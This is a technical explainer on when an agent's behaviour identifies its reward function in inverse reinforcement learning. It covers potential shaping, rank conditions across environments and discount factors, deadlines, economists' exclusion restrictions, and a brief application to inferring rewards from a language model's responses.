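# Using varied prompts, contexts and environments to narrow the rewards consistent with an agent's behaviour

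## Why the same behaviour fits many reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the observer models the agent as maximising it. Economists study nearly the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice, in agents such as car buyers and job seekers. In machine learning, the usual starting point is *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which proposed three algorithms and identified degeneracy as the central problem, meaning that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal.

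*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) illustrates the problem with a small maze. An agent can step in four directions or stay put. From every square, it takes a shortest path to a square marked x and stops there. The obvious explanation is that x carries a large reward and every other square carries none. Another is that a second square, y, also carries a reward, but one too small to be worth stopping for. The agent would then still finish at x, and would go through y whenever a shortest path to x allowed it. In this maze, the two explanations predict the same moves.

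The observer can find out whether the agent values y by moving the walls. Watching the same maze for longer wouldn't help, because the observer already knows what the agent does from every square. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, the agent goes to y instead of x whenever x is 11 or more steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

Suppose a reward loses a fifth of its value with each step of delay, the rate Amin and Singh use in their simulations. If x is seven steps further away than y, the extra delay reduces x to 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of its value. An agent that still chooses y must therefore value it at least about a fifth as much as x.

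### States, policies and values

A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In the maze, it is the square the agent stands on. An action is something the agent can do in a state. The transition dynamics are the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. Here the walls determine them, because a step into an open square succeeds and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 (0.8 in the example above) that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. States, actions, transition dynamics and discount factor together make up an environment. An environment plus a reward function is a Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures and explains that they share this framework.

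A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour. It gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent expects from state s onward. From it comes a score for each action, the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the places the agent might land.

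A strictly optimal agent takes the action with the highest score every time. Real behaviour rarely looks like that; the same driver at the same junction turns left on some days and right on others. Economists usually put this down to information that the observer lacks. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the agent sees more of the state than the outsider does, so a perfectly definite choice looks like a random one. Machine-learning researchers more often posit an entropy-regularised agent, which receives a bonus for keeping its choices spread out and therefore does choose at random, with better actions exponentially more likely:

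π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

The number λ sets how random the agent is. With λ = 1, an action that scores one point higher than its rival is about 2.7 times as likely. With λ = 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as likely, and as λ approaches zero the agent becomes strictly optimal. The agent's value function V includes the expected entropy bonuses as well as the rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the economists' model and the machine-learning one give identical choice probabilities when the hidden information consists of random shocks with a Gumbel distribution, so the two models can't be distinguished from behaviour in that case.

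Randomness in an agent's behaviour helps us infer its reward, because how often an entropy-regularised agent chooses each action shows how strongly it prefers some actions to others. A strictly optimal agent's choices show only which action it prefers most.

### What one environment leaves open

Give the observer every advantage: unlimited data, the exact policy, the transition dynamics, γ and λ. Which reward functions would produce that policy? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer this completely for the entropy-regularised agent. The consistent rewards are exactly those of the form

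r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where v is any function of the state whatsoever.

The term λ log π(a|s) comes directly from the agent's observed behaviour. It is close to zero for actions the agent nearly always takes and strongly negative for those it avoids. The term v(s) depends only on the current state, not on the action. The last term subtracts the discounted average of v over the states the action may lead to.

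For an entropy-regularised agent, λ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), the value of the action minus the value of the state. Writing out Q and rearranging shows that the true reward has the form above, with the agent's true value function as v. The converse also holds. For any v, an agent with the reward r given by the formula will behave exactly as observed and will have v as its value function. Behaviour in this one environment therefore gives no reason to prefer any v to any other.

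With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk unknown numbers. The policy supplies k probabilities in each state, but they must add up to 1, so only k − 1 of them are independent, or n(k − 1) in total. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. On a 10-by-10 grid with five moves per square, there are 500 unknowns and 400 independent probabilities, so 100 numbers are undetermined. More data on the same agent in the same grid improves the estimates of the 400 probabilities but still leaves 100 numbers undetermined.

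An agent's behaviour shows which actions it prefers in a given state. Kang points out that behaviour does not show how much of that preference comes from immediate reward and how much from the value of what comes later. Kang credits this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who established it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

In the extreme case, v is zero everywhere and the reward is just λ log π(a|s), so the log of the observed policy is itself a consistent reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states this as a lemma. This reward depends only on which moves the agent makes in which squares, and in the original maze those moves happen to end at x. With v at zero, the term that depends on the transition dynamics vanishes, so the reward produces the same policy in any maze with the same squares and moves.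 An agent with this reward and an agent rewarded for reaching x are therefore indistinguishable in the original maze, but if a new wall blocks the route, the first walks into it while the second goes round.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) formalise this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward consistent with the data gives the same answer for that use. Any of these rewards will do for copying the agent in the same maze, but not for predicting its behaviour elsewhere. Rawat and Rust give an economic example. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over the years, so past data alone could not show what a lower rate would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences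 behind Danish car purchases and then computed behaviour under tax rates that the country had not tried. For this they needed an estimate that did more than reproduce existing purchases.

Economists commonly supply the n missing numbers by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known in advance. In Rust's classic model of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, and the model takes its cost as given. This works well when the cost is known. Ng and Russell instead suggested choosing the consistent reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives. This is a sensible way to choose among the consistent rewards, but it adds no evidence about the agent.

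### Potential shaping

The free part of the formula, v(s) − γ E[v(s′)], was first used to train agents faster, under the name potential shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the idea with a bicycle that must travel along a row of four positions to reach a goal. Every move costs 1 point, and reaching the goal pays 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still costs 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it earns more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported this kind of failure in 1998. Their simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards the goal and lost nothing for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

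The repair is to charge for the return journey. Give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and add to each move the potential of the place it reaches minus the potential of the place it leaves. Forward moves still earn 2, but backward moves now cost 4, and a trip there and back loses 2 points, just as it did before anyone meddled. With discounting, and with Φ for the potential, the added term is

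γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When these terms are summed along any endless path, they cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, because each later state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted, equally discounted, on departure. Shaping therefore moves credit between steps but changes the total for every plan from that state by the same amount, so the ranking of plans stays the same. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, the potential is −v, so the consistent rewards are the log-policy reward and all its shapings.

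Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping of the reward preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling can alter the optimal policy in some environment.

The effect of varying the environment depends on whether the reward can include the next state, s′. Ng and colleagues allow this, so the shaping term is calculated from the state the agent actually reaches. It leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged under any transition dynamics, as long as the discount factor is the same. Cao and colleagues use a reward r(s,a) that depends only on the state and action. A shaped reward must then include an average over next states, which is specific to one maze. When the walls move, the same action leads somewhere else, so the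 average is wrong and the shaping terms no longer cancel. Behaviour in a second maze can therefore expose a false reward.

### Ambiguity that another experiment can remove

Amin and Singh sort the ambiguity by whether any experiment could remove it. No experiment can remove what they call representational unidentifiability. Adding the same number to the reward of every state raises every plan's total by the same amount, so no choice changes. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves a strictly optimal agent's behaviour unchanged. They compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They reasonably don't count this ambiguity as ignorance about the agent, and they rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1.

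No sequence of experiments on a strictly optimal agent can rule out a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so anything the agent does is consistent with it. Amin and Singh therefore require a correct inference only when the true reward is not constant.

All other cases are experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. The question about y is an example.

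For strictly optimal agents, a test due to Ng and Russell shows how further experiments help. In the version that Amin and Singh use, each state s has a reward R(s), and a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the policy. The inequality means that the agent never gains by taking action a once and then returning to its usual behaviour. Each such condition is linear in R, so it restricts the possible rewards to one side of a plane, and the consistent rewards are those in the region that satisfies every condition. A new environment adds conditions, which can shrink this region but never enlarge it, so a reward that looked like the best choice after one maze may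 be ruled out after a second.

More reward functions are usually consistent with an optimal agent's behaviour than with an entropy-regularised agent's. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal policy determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions best. These changes include shaping, but also changes to the penalty for inferior actions. If an optimal agent never turns left in some corridor, turning left might be slightly worse or catastrophic. An entropy-regularised agent sometimes turns left, and we can infer how much worse that is from how often it does so.

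The entropy-regularised agent's rewards are easier to infer in two other ways. Constant rewards would make it choose uniformly at random, so any visible preference rules them out. If the observer knows λ, the scale of the rewards can also be inferred, because doubling them all makes the agent noticeably less random. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers model travellers' choices, points out that rescaling the reward and the noise level together produces the same behaviour, so the scale can't be inferred when λ is unknown. Even when λ is known, an added constant remains undetermined. A reward is identified up to a constant when every reward consistent with the behaviour differs from the true one only by the same number added everywhere, and behaviour alone can't identify it more precisely than that.

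Even adding a constant is harmless only if the agent cannot control how long the episode lasts, according to the same review. An agent that loses 1 point per step until it leaves a maze will hurry to the exit. If 2 points are added to every step, it gains 1 point per step by staying, so it may never leave. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming the process never ends.

### What a reward would mean for a language model

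The same mathematics applies to a language model once we define its states and actions. In the simplest version, which *Learning from Failures* (2025) uses, the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and a hidden reward function scores the response. There is no next state, so there are no future rewards to consider, but many reward functions can still fit the same responses. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over reward functions from a model's responses to a set of prompts, and uses the spread of that distribution to measure how much uncertainty about the reward remains.

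A reward function in this sense rationalises a model's outputs. It is a set of numbers under which a reward-maximising agent of the assumed kind would choose those outputs. The model need not represent the numbers, compute with them, or want anything. The one-environment formula gives a consistent reward for any policy that assigns every action a positive probability. Even a table of canned responses with fixed probabilities has one, namely the logs of those probabilities. Finding a reward that fits a model in one setting is therefore no evidence that the model pursues a goal, because a fitting reward exists whether or not it does.

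A single reward function may not fit an agent's behaviour across several settings. Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward function up to a constant, provided that the agent pursues the same reward in both. For a language model, we can vary the prompts, the system instructions, and the tools and files it can act on. How far can such variation narrow the set of rewards consistent with the model's behaviour, and does any single reward function fit that behaviour across contexts?

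## What two environments or two discount factors determine

In one environment, behaviour leaves one number per state, v(s), undetermined. Suppose the observer now watches the agent in a second environment with the same states and actions, and assumes that the reward hasn't changed. The transition dynamics may differ, or the discount factor, or both. Call the two policies π₁ and π₂, the discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and the agent's value functions v₁ and v₂. The one-environment formula holds in each environment, for the same reward:

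r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)]

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)]

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state under the dynamics of each environment. The left-hand sides are equal, so subtracting one line from the other removes the unknown reward:

{v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)]} − {v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)]} = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s)

The right-hand side contains only observed behaviour. The only unknowns on the left are the two value functions, and the equations are linear in them. There is one equation for each state-action pair, so n states and k actions give nk equations in 2n unknowns. The 10-by-10 grid with five moves per square gives 500 equations in 200 unknowns. Once the observer has v₁, the first formula gives the reward.

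Having more equations than unknowns isn't enough, because some of the equations may repeat what others already imply. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions w₁ and w₂ for which the left-hand side is zero:

w₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[w₂(s′)], for every s and a

The left side of this equation is a shaping term for the first environment, and the right side is a shaping term for the second. A solution is therefore a change to the reward that is shaping in both environments, so it alters behaviour in neither. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if at least one of w₁ and w₂ is constant in every solution. They prove that, for two entropy-regularised agents with the same reward in such a pair, the reward consistent with both policies either doesn't exist or is unique up to an added constant.

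The first possibility lets the observer check the assumption that both policies share a reward. On the 10-by-10 grid, at most 199 of the 500 equations can be independent (the next subsection explains why), so the two policies must satisfy at least 301 conditions if a single reward explains both. Two unrelated policies would almost certainly violate some of these conditions, so a reward that fits both environments is some evidence that the agent has a goal, unlike a reward that fits only one.

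In practice, the observer estimates the policies from samples, so the equations never hold exactly, and the observer must test whether the misfit exceeds sampling error. If it does, the agent may be pursuing different rewards in the two environments, or it may not choose in the way the model assumes.

### The rank condition

The value-distinguishing condition concerns every possible pair of functions, which makes it awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation that a computer can do directly. Write P₁(a) and P₂(a) for the matrices of transition probabilities under action a in the two environments, and I for the identity matrix. Each action contributes a block of n rows:

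[ I − γ₁P₁(a)   I − γ₂P₂(a) ]

Stacking the blocks for all k actions gives a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns, where n is the number of states (|S| in the paper). The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it contains 2n − 1 independent equations.

A unique solution for the 2n unknowns would need rank 2n. But adding a constant c to every reward changes no choice in either environment. It raises every value in the first environment by c/(1 − γ₁) and every value in the second by c/(1 − γ₂), and the equations still hold. With γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.5, for example, an extra point per step adds 10 to every value in the first environment and 2 to every value in the second. One direction in the space of solutions therefore always stays free, so the rank is at most 2n − 1.

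If the rank is lower still, another pair w₁, w₂ solves the equation with zero on the right. Neither function can be constant, because if w₁ were constant, w₂ would have to be constant too, and the pair would be the one just described. A non-constant w₁ changes the reward by different amounts in different places, so the remaining ambiguity is more than an added constant. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

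The matrix depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors, so an experimenter can check whether a pair of environments would suffice before observing an agent in them. The same construction also works for more than two environments. With three, the required rank is 3n − 1.

Rolland and colleagues show that the result also holds when any other strongly convex function replaces the entropy bonus in keeping the agent's choices spread out. The observer still has to know which function it is.

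### When only the discount factor changes

Suppose that the agent acts in the same maze twice, and is more patient the first time than the second. The transition matrices are now the same, and the equation for w₁ and w₂ becomes

w₁ − w₂ = P(a)(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂), for every a

The left-hand side doesn't mention the action, so the right-hand side must come out the same whichever action we put in. Write u for γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂. Then u is a function of the state whose expected value one step ahead is the same under every action, or in symbols

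(P(a₁) − P(aᵢ))u = 0, for every other action aᵢ

If the matrix formed by stacking these differences between transition matrices has rank n − 1, the only functions u that satisfy all the equations are constants. Then γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ and w₁ − w₂ are each constant across states. This gives the same two equations in two unknowns for every state, so w₁ and w₂ are constant as well. Rolland and colleagues prove that this rank condition is both necessary and sufficient. It doesn't depend on the discount factors, so in principle any two different ones will do.

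The rank is simpler to check in environments without randomness. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The rank is n − 1 exactly when chains of links join all the states. Cao and colleagues proved this rule for a different problem, using behaviour in one environment to find a reward that depends only on the state. Rolland and colleagues point out that the two problems have the same condition.

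In a maze where the agent can step to a neighbouring square or stay put, every square is linked to its neighbours, so the condition holds for any connected maze. If the agent has to move at every step, the squares behave like those of a chessboard. Each move takes the agent to a square of the other colour, and no black square is linked to a white one. The observer can't tell whether the agent likes standing on black squares, even by making it more or less patient, because the agent stands on one every second step whatever it does.

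Cao and colleagues also study a one-dimensional control problem, in which the agent steers a single continuous quantity, the dynamics are linear and the reward is quadratic. Observing one policy leaves two coefficients of the reward undetermined, in addition to the constant. Observing a second policy, under a different discount factor, always determines those two coefficients.

An experimenter can compare two discount factors by observing two agents who share a reward but differ in patience, which is how Cao and colleagues set up the theorem, or can change a single agent's effective discount factor by ending each episode at random. If the process continues after each step with probability p and otherwise stops with no further reward, the agent's effective discount factor is p times the original. With p = 0.56, an agent that discounts at 0.9 behaves as if it discounted at about 0.5.

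### An example with two states

Suppose an environment has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. Each action leads to the state with the same number, whatever the current state. With γ = 0.9 and a function v where v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1, the shaping term for state s and action a is v(s) − 0.9v(a). This change to the reward goes undetected under a second discount factor of 0.5 only if there is a function u such that u(s) − 0.5u(a) = v(s) − 0.9v(a) for all four state-action pairs.

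| State, action | Shaping term at γ = 0.9 | Equation for u at γ = 0.5 | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5u(0) = 0 | u(0) = 0 |
| 0, 1 | −0.9 | u(0) − 0.5u(1) = −0.9 | u(1) = 1.8 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | u(1) − 0.5u(0) = 1 | u(1) = 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.5u(1) = 0.1 | u(1) = 0.2 |

The last three rows require three different values of u(1), so there is no such function.

Two entropy-regularised agents with λ = 1 illustrate the difference in behaviour. The first has a reward of zero everywhere. The second has the four shaping terms as its reward, so it loses 0.9 points when it moves to state 1 and gains 1 point on the next step for being there. At γ = 0.9, the discounted gain equals the loss, so both agents are indifferent and choose each action half the time. At γ = 0.5, the gain is worth only 0.5, so moving to state 1 gives the second agent a net loss of 0.4. It now chooses that move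 with probability 1/(1 + e^0.4), or about 40%, while the first agent still chooses it half the time. About 100 observed choices would separate the two agents by two standard errors.

An observer who sees the second agent's two policies can also work backwards. Write d₁ for v₁(1) − v₁(0) and d₂ for v₂(1) − v₂(0). In each environment the agent behaves the same way in both states, and the equations then reduce to

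d₁ = d₂ and 0.9d₁ − 0.5d₂ = 0.4

where 0.4 is the log of the ratio between the second agent's two choice probabilities at γ = 0.5. The solution is d₁ = d₂ = 1. Putting this into the one-environment formula returns the rewards 0, −0.9, 1 and 0.1, plus an unknown constant.

Both rank conditions hold here. Under action 0 every row of the transition matrix is (1, 0), and under action 1 every row is (0, 1). The difference between the two matrices has two identical rows, (1, −1), so its rank is 1, which is |S| − 1. The full 4 by 4 stacked matrix has rank 3. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 would also satisfy both conditions, but the second agent would choose state 1 about 49.8% of the time, and the observer would need a very large sample to detect the difference.

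### Numerical checks

Cao and colleagues tested the discount-factor case on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. They used a numerical optimiser to search, from six random starting points, for a reward that would reproduce the agent's exact policy at γ = 0.95. The rewards it found reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy at γ = 0.25, the search recovered the true reward each time, up to a constant shift, with errors about a tenth as large as before. They attributed the remaining error to the optimiser.

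That experiment recovers the reward but doesn't check the condition under which the theorem guarantees recovery. Rolland and colleagues checked the condition separately, using random transition matrices for 18 states and 5 actions, drawn with 100 different seeds. The stacked matrix has 36 columns, so the required rank is 35, and all 100 draws had that rank.

A perfect score on random matrices is expected, because a matrix filled at random almost always has the highest rank it can have. The result does show that the general form of the problem doesn't lower the rank. But real environments aren't random, and their regularities could make some equations redundant.

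Rolland and colleagues' second check is closer to an environment someone might build. It uses a grid of 100 squares with four moves. A move works as intended with probability 1 − α, and with probability α the agent lands on a random neighbouring square instead. A move off the edge leaves the agent where it is. One environment had α = 0.4 and the other α = 0.2, with a discount factor of 0.9 in both. This modest change in noise was enough for the rank condition to hold. Keeping the noise fixed and varying the discount factor also worked. In both cases they recovered the reward up to a constant.

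These successes assume that the policies and transition probabilities are known exactly. Some realistic environments fail the condition, such as those with exogenous variables, which the agent's actions never influence.

### A deadline instead of a second environment

The one-environment ambiguity was derived for a process that never ends. An agent that knows it has a fixed number of steps left behaves differently as the deadline approaches. On the last step, its choices depend only on the immediate reward, as if its discount factor were zero. On the step before, they also depend on the reward it can get on the last step. If the reward function stays the same throughout, the observer in effect sees the agent plan over several different horizons in a single environment.

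In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) showed how far behaviour determines reward in environments without randomness. With the entropy weight λ set to 1, the probability that an entropy-regularised agent follows a given path is proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. If the agent takes one path twice as often as another from the same starting point, the first path's total reward is higher by log 2, or about 0.69. Behaviour therefore determines the total reward of every path, up to a constant for each starting point.

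The observer still has to split the totals into rewards for single steps. Each path gives a linear equation whose coefficients count how often the path uses each state-action pair. The observer can solve the equations if enough paths have independent counts.

All the paths must have the same length, because the deadline is the same for all of them. Cao and colleagues, who extended the result to random dynamics and to a known reward at the end, give an example with three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. It starts at A and acts seven times. The unknowns are the values of A, B and C to an agent with one step left, because the last-step policy and these three numbers together give the reward. With no discounting, three of the possible routes have these counts:

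| Route | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The three rows are independent. For each route, the counts multiplied by the unknown values, plus a quantity the observer can calculate from the policies, must equal the total value of starting at A. That total is unknown, but changing it only shifts the three values by a common amount, so the reward is determined up to a constant.

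The example works because A lies on a two-step loop, A–B–A, and a three-step loop, A–C–B–A, whose lengths have no common factor. The agent can combine these loops to return to A after any number of steps from two upwards and then go to any state, so routes to different states can all end at the same time. If every loop had an even length, the example would be like the chessboard, where a bonus for black squares adds the same amount to every path from a given start.

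Kim and colleagues consider deterministic environments where the agent can get from any state and action to any other. They prove that, with a long enough deadline, the agent's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the lengths of the environment's loops have no common factor greater than 1. One place where the agent can stand still is enough, because standing still is a loop of length 1. They therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value from how they run a maze to build the maze so that a mouse can stay where it is.

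Cao and colleagues show that if the agent can stand still at its starting state and can reach every other state within d moves, a deadline of d + 1 steps is long enough. From the corner of a 10-by-10 grid, the furthest square is 18 moves away, so 19 steps are enough.

If the agent can never return to its starting state, the rewards there stay ambiguous however long the deadline. The agent collects exactly one reward there, on its first step. Adding 5 points to every action in that state adds 5 to the total for every path, so the agent's choices don't change. The observer can find out which actions the agent prefers there, but can't compare their rewards with rewards elsewhere.

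The result can fail when the dynamics are random. In an example from Kim and colleagues, every action sends the agent to a state drawn uniformly at random, and one state is worth 10 more points than the others. The agent can't reach that state more often by choosing differently, so it picks its actions at random, as it would if all states were equally good. Cao and colleagues restore the theorem for random dynamics by requiring that the agent have enough control over its next state. In each state, it must have as many actions with linearly independent effects as there are states it might land in next.

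Their general condition is laborious to check directly because it involves every possible sequence of actions, and four actions over 15 steps give more than 250 million. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, replaced it with a test that runs in polynomial time. They applied the test to a 5-by-5 grid in which moves succeed 90% of the time and the deadline is 15 steps. The policy determined the reward up to a constant from any starting square. When they made it impossible to stay on the same square, the policy no longer did so, as the chessboard argument predicts. They also tried a grid with a strip of squares that the agent could leave but not enter, and started the agent inside the strip. The reward was again ambiguous, in the squares of the strip.

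If the agent has a deadline, the observer doesn't need a second environment, but does need the agent's policy at each number of remaining steps, and so has to watch many short episodes instead of one long one. The agent must also know when the deadline is, and its reward must not depend on the time. An arbitrary policy generally won't fit any time-independent reward, so here too the observer can find that the assumption is false.

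### Precedents in economics

The theorems above all assume that the discount factors are known. In the two-state example, suppose the true discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5 but the observer believes the second is 0.6. The equations become d₁ = d₂ and 0.9d₁ − 0.6d₂ = 0.4, which give d₁ = d₂ = 1.33 instead of 1. The inferred rewards are 0, −1.2, 1.33 and 0.13. These are wrong but fit both policies perfectly, so the observer has no sign of the mistake.

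Economists have worked on this problem for longer than machine-learning researchers, because they usually can't observe how patient a buyer is. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that an observer must supply three things before choices determine rewards: the distribution of the random shocks to the agent's preferences, the discount factor, and the current and future rewards of one reference option. Once the observer fixes all three, exactly one set of rewards for the other options fits the data. If the observer changes any of them, a different set of rewards fits equally well. An agent with no interest in the future can therefore make the same choices as a far-sighted one, a point they credit to Charles Manski (1993).

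The two-environment theorem keeps the first two of these assumptions and replaces the third with observations of the agent in a second environment. As Kang explains, fixing the reference option's reward in every state lets the observer calculate the agent's value function from how often the agent takes that option. With a second value-distinguishing environment, the observer can calculate the same values from behaviour without fixing that reward, provided that the reward is the same in both environments.

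Economists can rarely build a second environment, so they look for one in their data using exclusion restrictions, which are variables that change what the agent can expect in the future but not what it gains now. Abbring and Daljord (2020) collect examples in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*. Studies of green technology use regulation that changes a household's future expenses but not its present ones. A study of textbooks uses the expected resale price, and a study of game consoles uses the expected quality of future releases. Two otherwise identical households that face different future regulations resemble one agent in two environments with the same reward and different transition dynamics.

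The economists' assumption is weaker than the theorem's. The two-environment theorem requires the whole reward function to match across environments, while an exclusion restriction in its simplest form requires only that one option in one state have the same immediate reward as some option in another state. The economists also try to learn less. They fix the reference option's reward, usually at zero, and use the restriction to find the discount factor. This is possible because a more patient agent should respond more strongly to news about the future.

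Abbring and Daljord show that one such variable doesn't always determine the discount factor exactly, contrary to what was commonly assumed. An exclusion restriction gives one equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown, but the equation can have several solutions. The number of solutions is finite if we leave out discount factors very close to 1.

In a simplified case, news makes an option's prospects one point better in the next period and one point worse in the period after. An agent with discount factor β responds in proportion to β − β². This is 0.21 for both β = 0.3 and β = 0.7, so a fairly impatient agent and a fairly patient one react identically. The ambiguity can disappear when the effects of a choice die out quickly. Abbring and Daljord prove that the discount factor is unique in optimal stopping problems, where one choice ends the process, and in renewal problems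 such as replacing a bus engine, where one choice resets it.

Magnac and Thesmar proved that a single restriction can be enough, but their result uses a different restriction, which requires two states to share what they call the current value of an option. This value compares taking the option now and the reference option next period with taking the reference option both times, assuming the best available choices afterwards in either case. If two states have the same current value but different prospects, the observer can find the discount factor with a single division.

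The current value itself includes rewards from later periods, so it is hard to think of a real event that would change an agent's prospects without changing the current value. Abbring and Daljord report that applied researchers often cite Magnac and Thesmar's result as though it concerned immediate rewards. One study of where people choose to live relied on the past quality of a neighbourhood's amenities, which helps to predict their future quality but doesn't affect how much people enjoy living there now. That variable can narrow the discount factor to a few values, but Magnac and Thesmar's result doesn't guarantee a single value.

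Exclusion restrictions also make the models testable. Without them, a dynamic discrete choice model can fit any data on states and choices. With a restriction, it may be that no discount factor between 0 and 1 solves the equation, in which case the restriction or some other part of the model must be wrong. In the simplified case above, β − β² is never greater than 0.25, so an observed response of 0.3 would show that the news had changed something other than the agent's prospects, or that the agent doesn't discount the future as the model assumes.

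## Where more variation does not help

Two environments determine the reward up to a constant only if they satisfy the rank condition. In some settings, no set of environments satisfies it, however large. Even when the environments do satisfy it, they may be so similar that a realistic amount of data can't separate the candidate rewards, or the observer may have the wrong model of how the agent chooses.

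### Events the agent cannot influence

Suppose every day in the maze is either wet or dry, and the agent can't affect the weather. If we add 5 points to every reward on wet days, the agent collects the bonus whatever it does. Every plan's expected total rises by the same amount, so the agent's choices don't change. The same is true in a rainier maze, in a maze where rain floods some of the corridors, and for a less patient agent, so none of these variations can show whether the agent likes rain.

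Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state contains an exogenous variable, such as the weather, no number of environments determines the reward up to a constant. The theorem requires only that the variable's next value depend on nothing but its present value. The variable may affect everything else in the state, and its probabilities may differ from one environment to the next.

The proof constructs a change to the reward that no environment can detect. Let f(e) be a bonus that depends only on the value e of the exogenous variable, and let wᵢ(e) be the total discounted bonus that the agent can expect from e onward in environment i. Then

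wᵢ(e) − γᵢ Eᵢ[wᵢ(e′)] = f(e)

The left-hand side is a shaping term for environment i, and the right-hand side is the same in every environment. The bonus is therefore a shaping term in every environment, so it never changes the agent's behaviour. If the variable has m possible values, the observer can freely choose a bonus for each, so at least m numbers stay undetermined instead of one. Under the theorem, the observer may still be able to learn which squares the agent prefers on wet days, or on dry days, but cannot compare rewards on wet days with rewards on dry days.

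The theorem assumes that the agent cannot control the variable in any environment. If the observer can build a maze with one door into the rain and another into the sunshine, the agent's choice of door is evidence about which weather it prefers.

Exogenous variables are common in economics. Rolland and colleagues test a standard investment model in which a firm's state consists of its capital and its productivity. The firm chooses how much to invest, which determines its capital in the next period, while productivity drifts at random. With 20 levels of each, there are 400 states, and the rank condition requires a rank of 799. Two environments that differ in how volatile productivity is give a rank of only 552.

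That leaves 248 free numbers. The theorem accounts for 20 of them, one for each productivity level. Another 19 remain because capital responds to investment in the same way in both environments, so a shaping term whose potential depends only on capital is the same in both and goes undetected. Most of the other 209 presumably remain because the two productivity processes differ so little. Better-chosen environments, such as ones with different depreciation rates, could reduce both of these groups, but not the first 20.

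Their other example is a grid of 100 squares with wind. At each step the wind blows in one of four random directions and pushes the agent one square further that way. The state includes the current wind, which makes 400 states, and the environments differ in how often each wind blows. Each additional agent reduced the ambiguity up to the fourth, and more agents after that made no difference.

Rolland and colleagues conjecture that this number is linked to the number of wind directions, and the algebra supports this. A wind distribution is a list of four probabilities, so once the observer has seen four linearly independent lists, any fifth is a weighted combination of them. Because the equations are linear in these probabilities, a fifth environment adds no information beyond the first four. Shaping based on the agent's position also survives, because the same move in the same wind leads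 to the same square in every environment. This part of the ambiguity does not depend on the wind being exogenous, and moving the walls would help reduce it, but changing the wind again would not.

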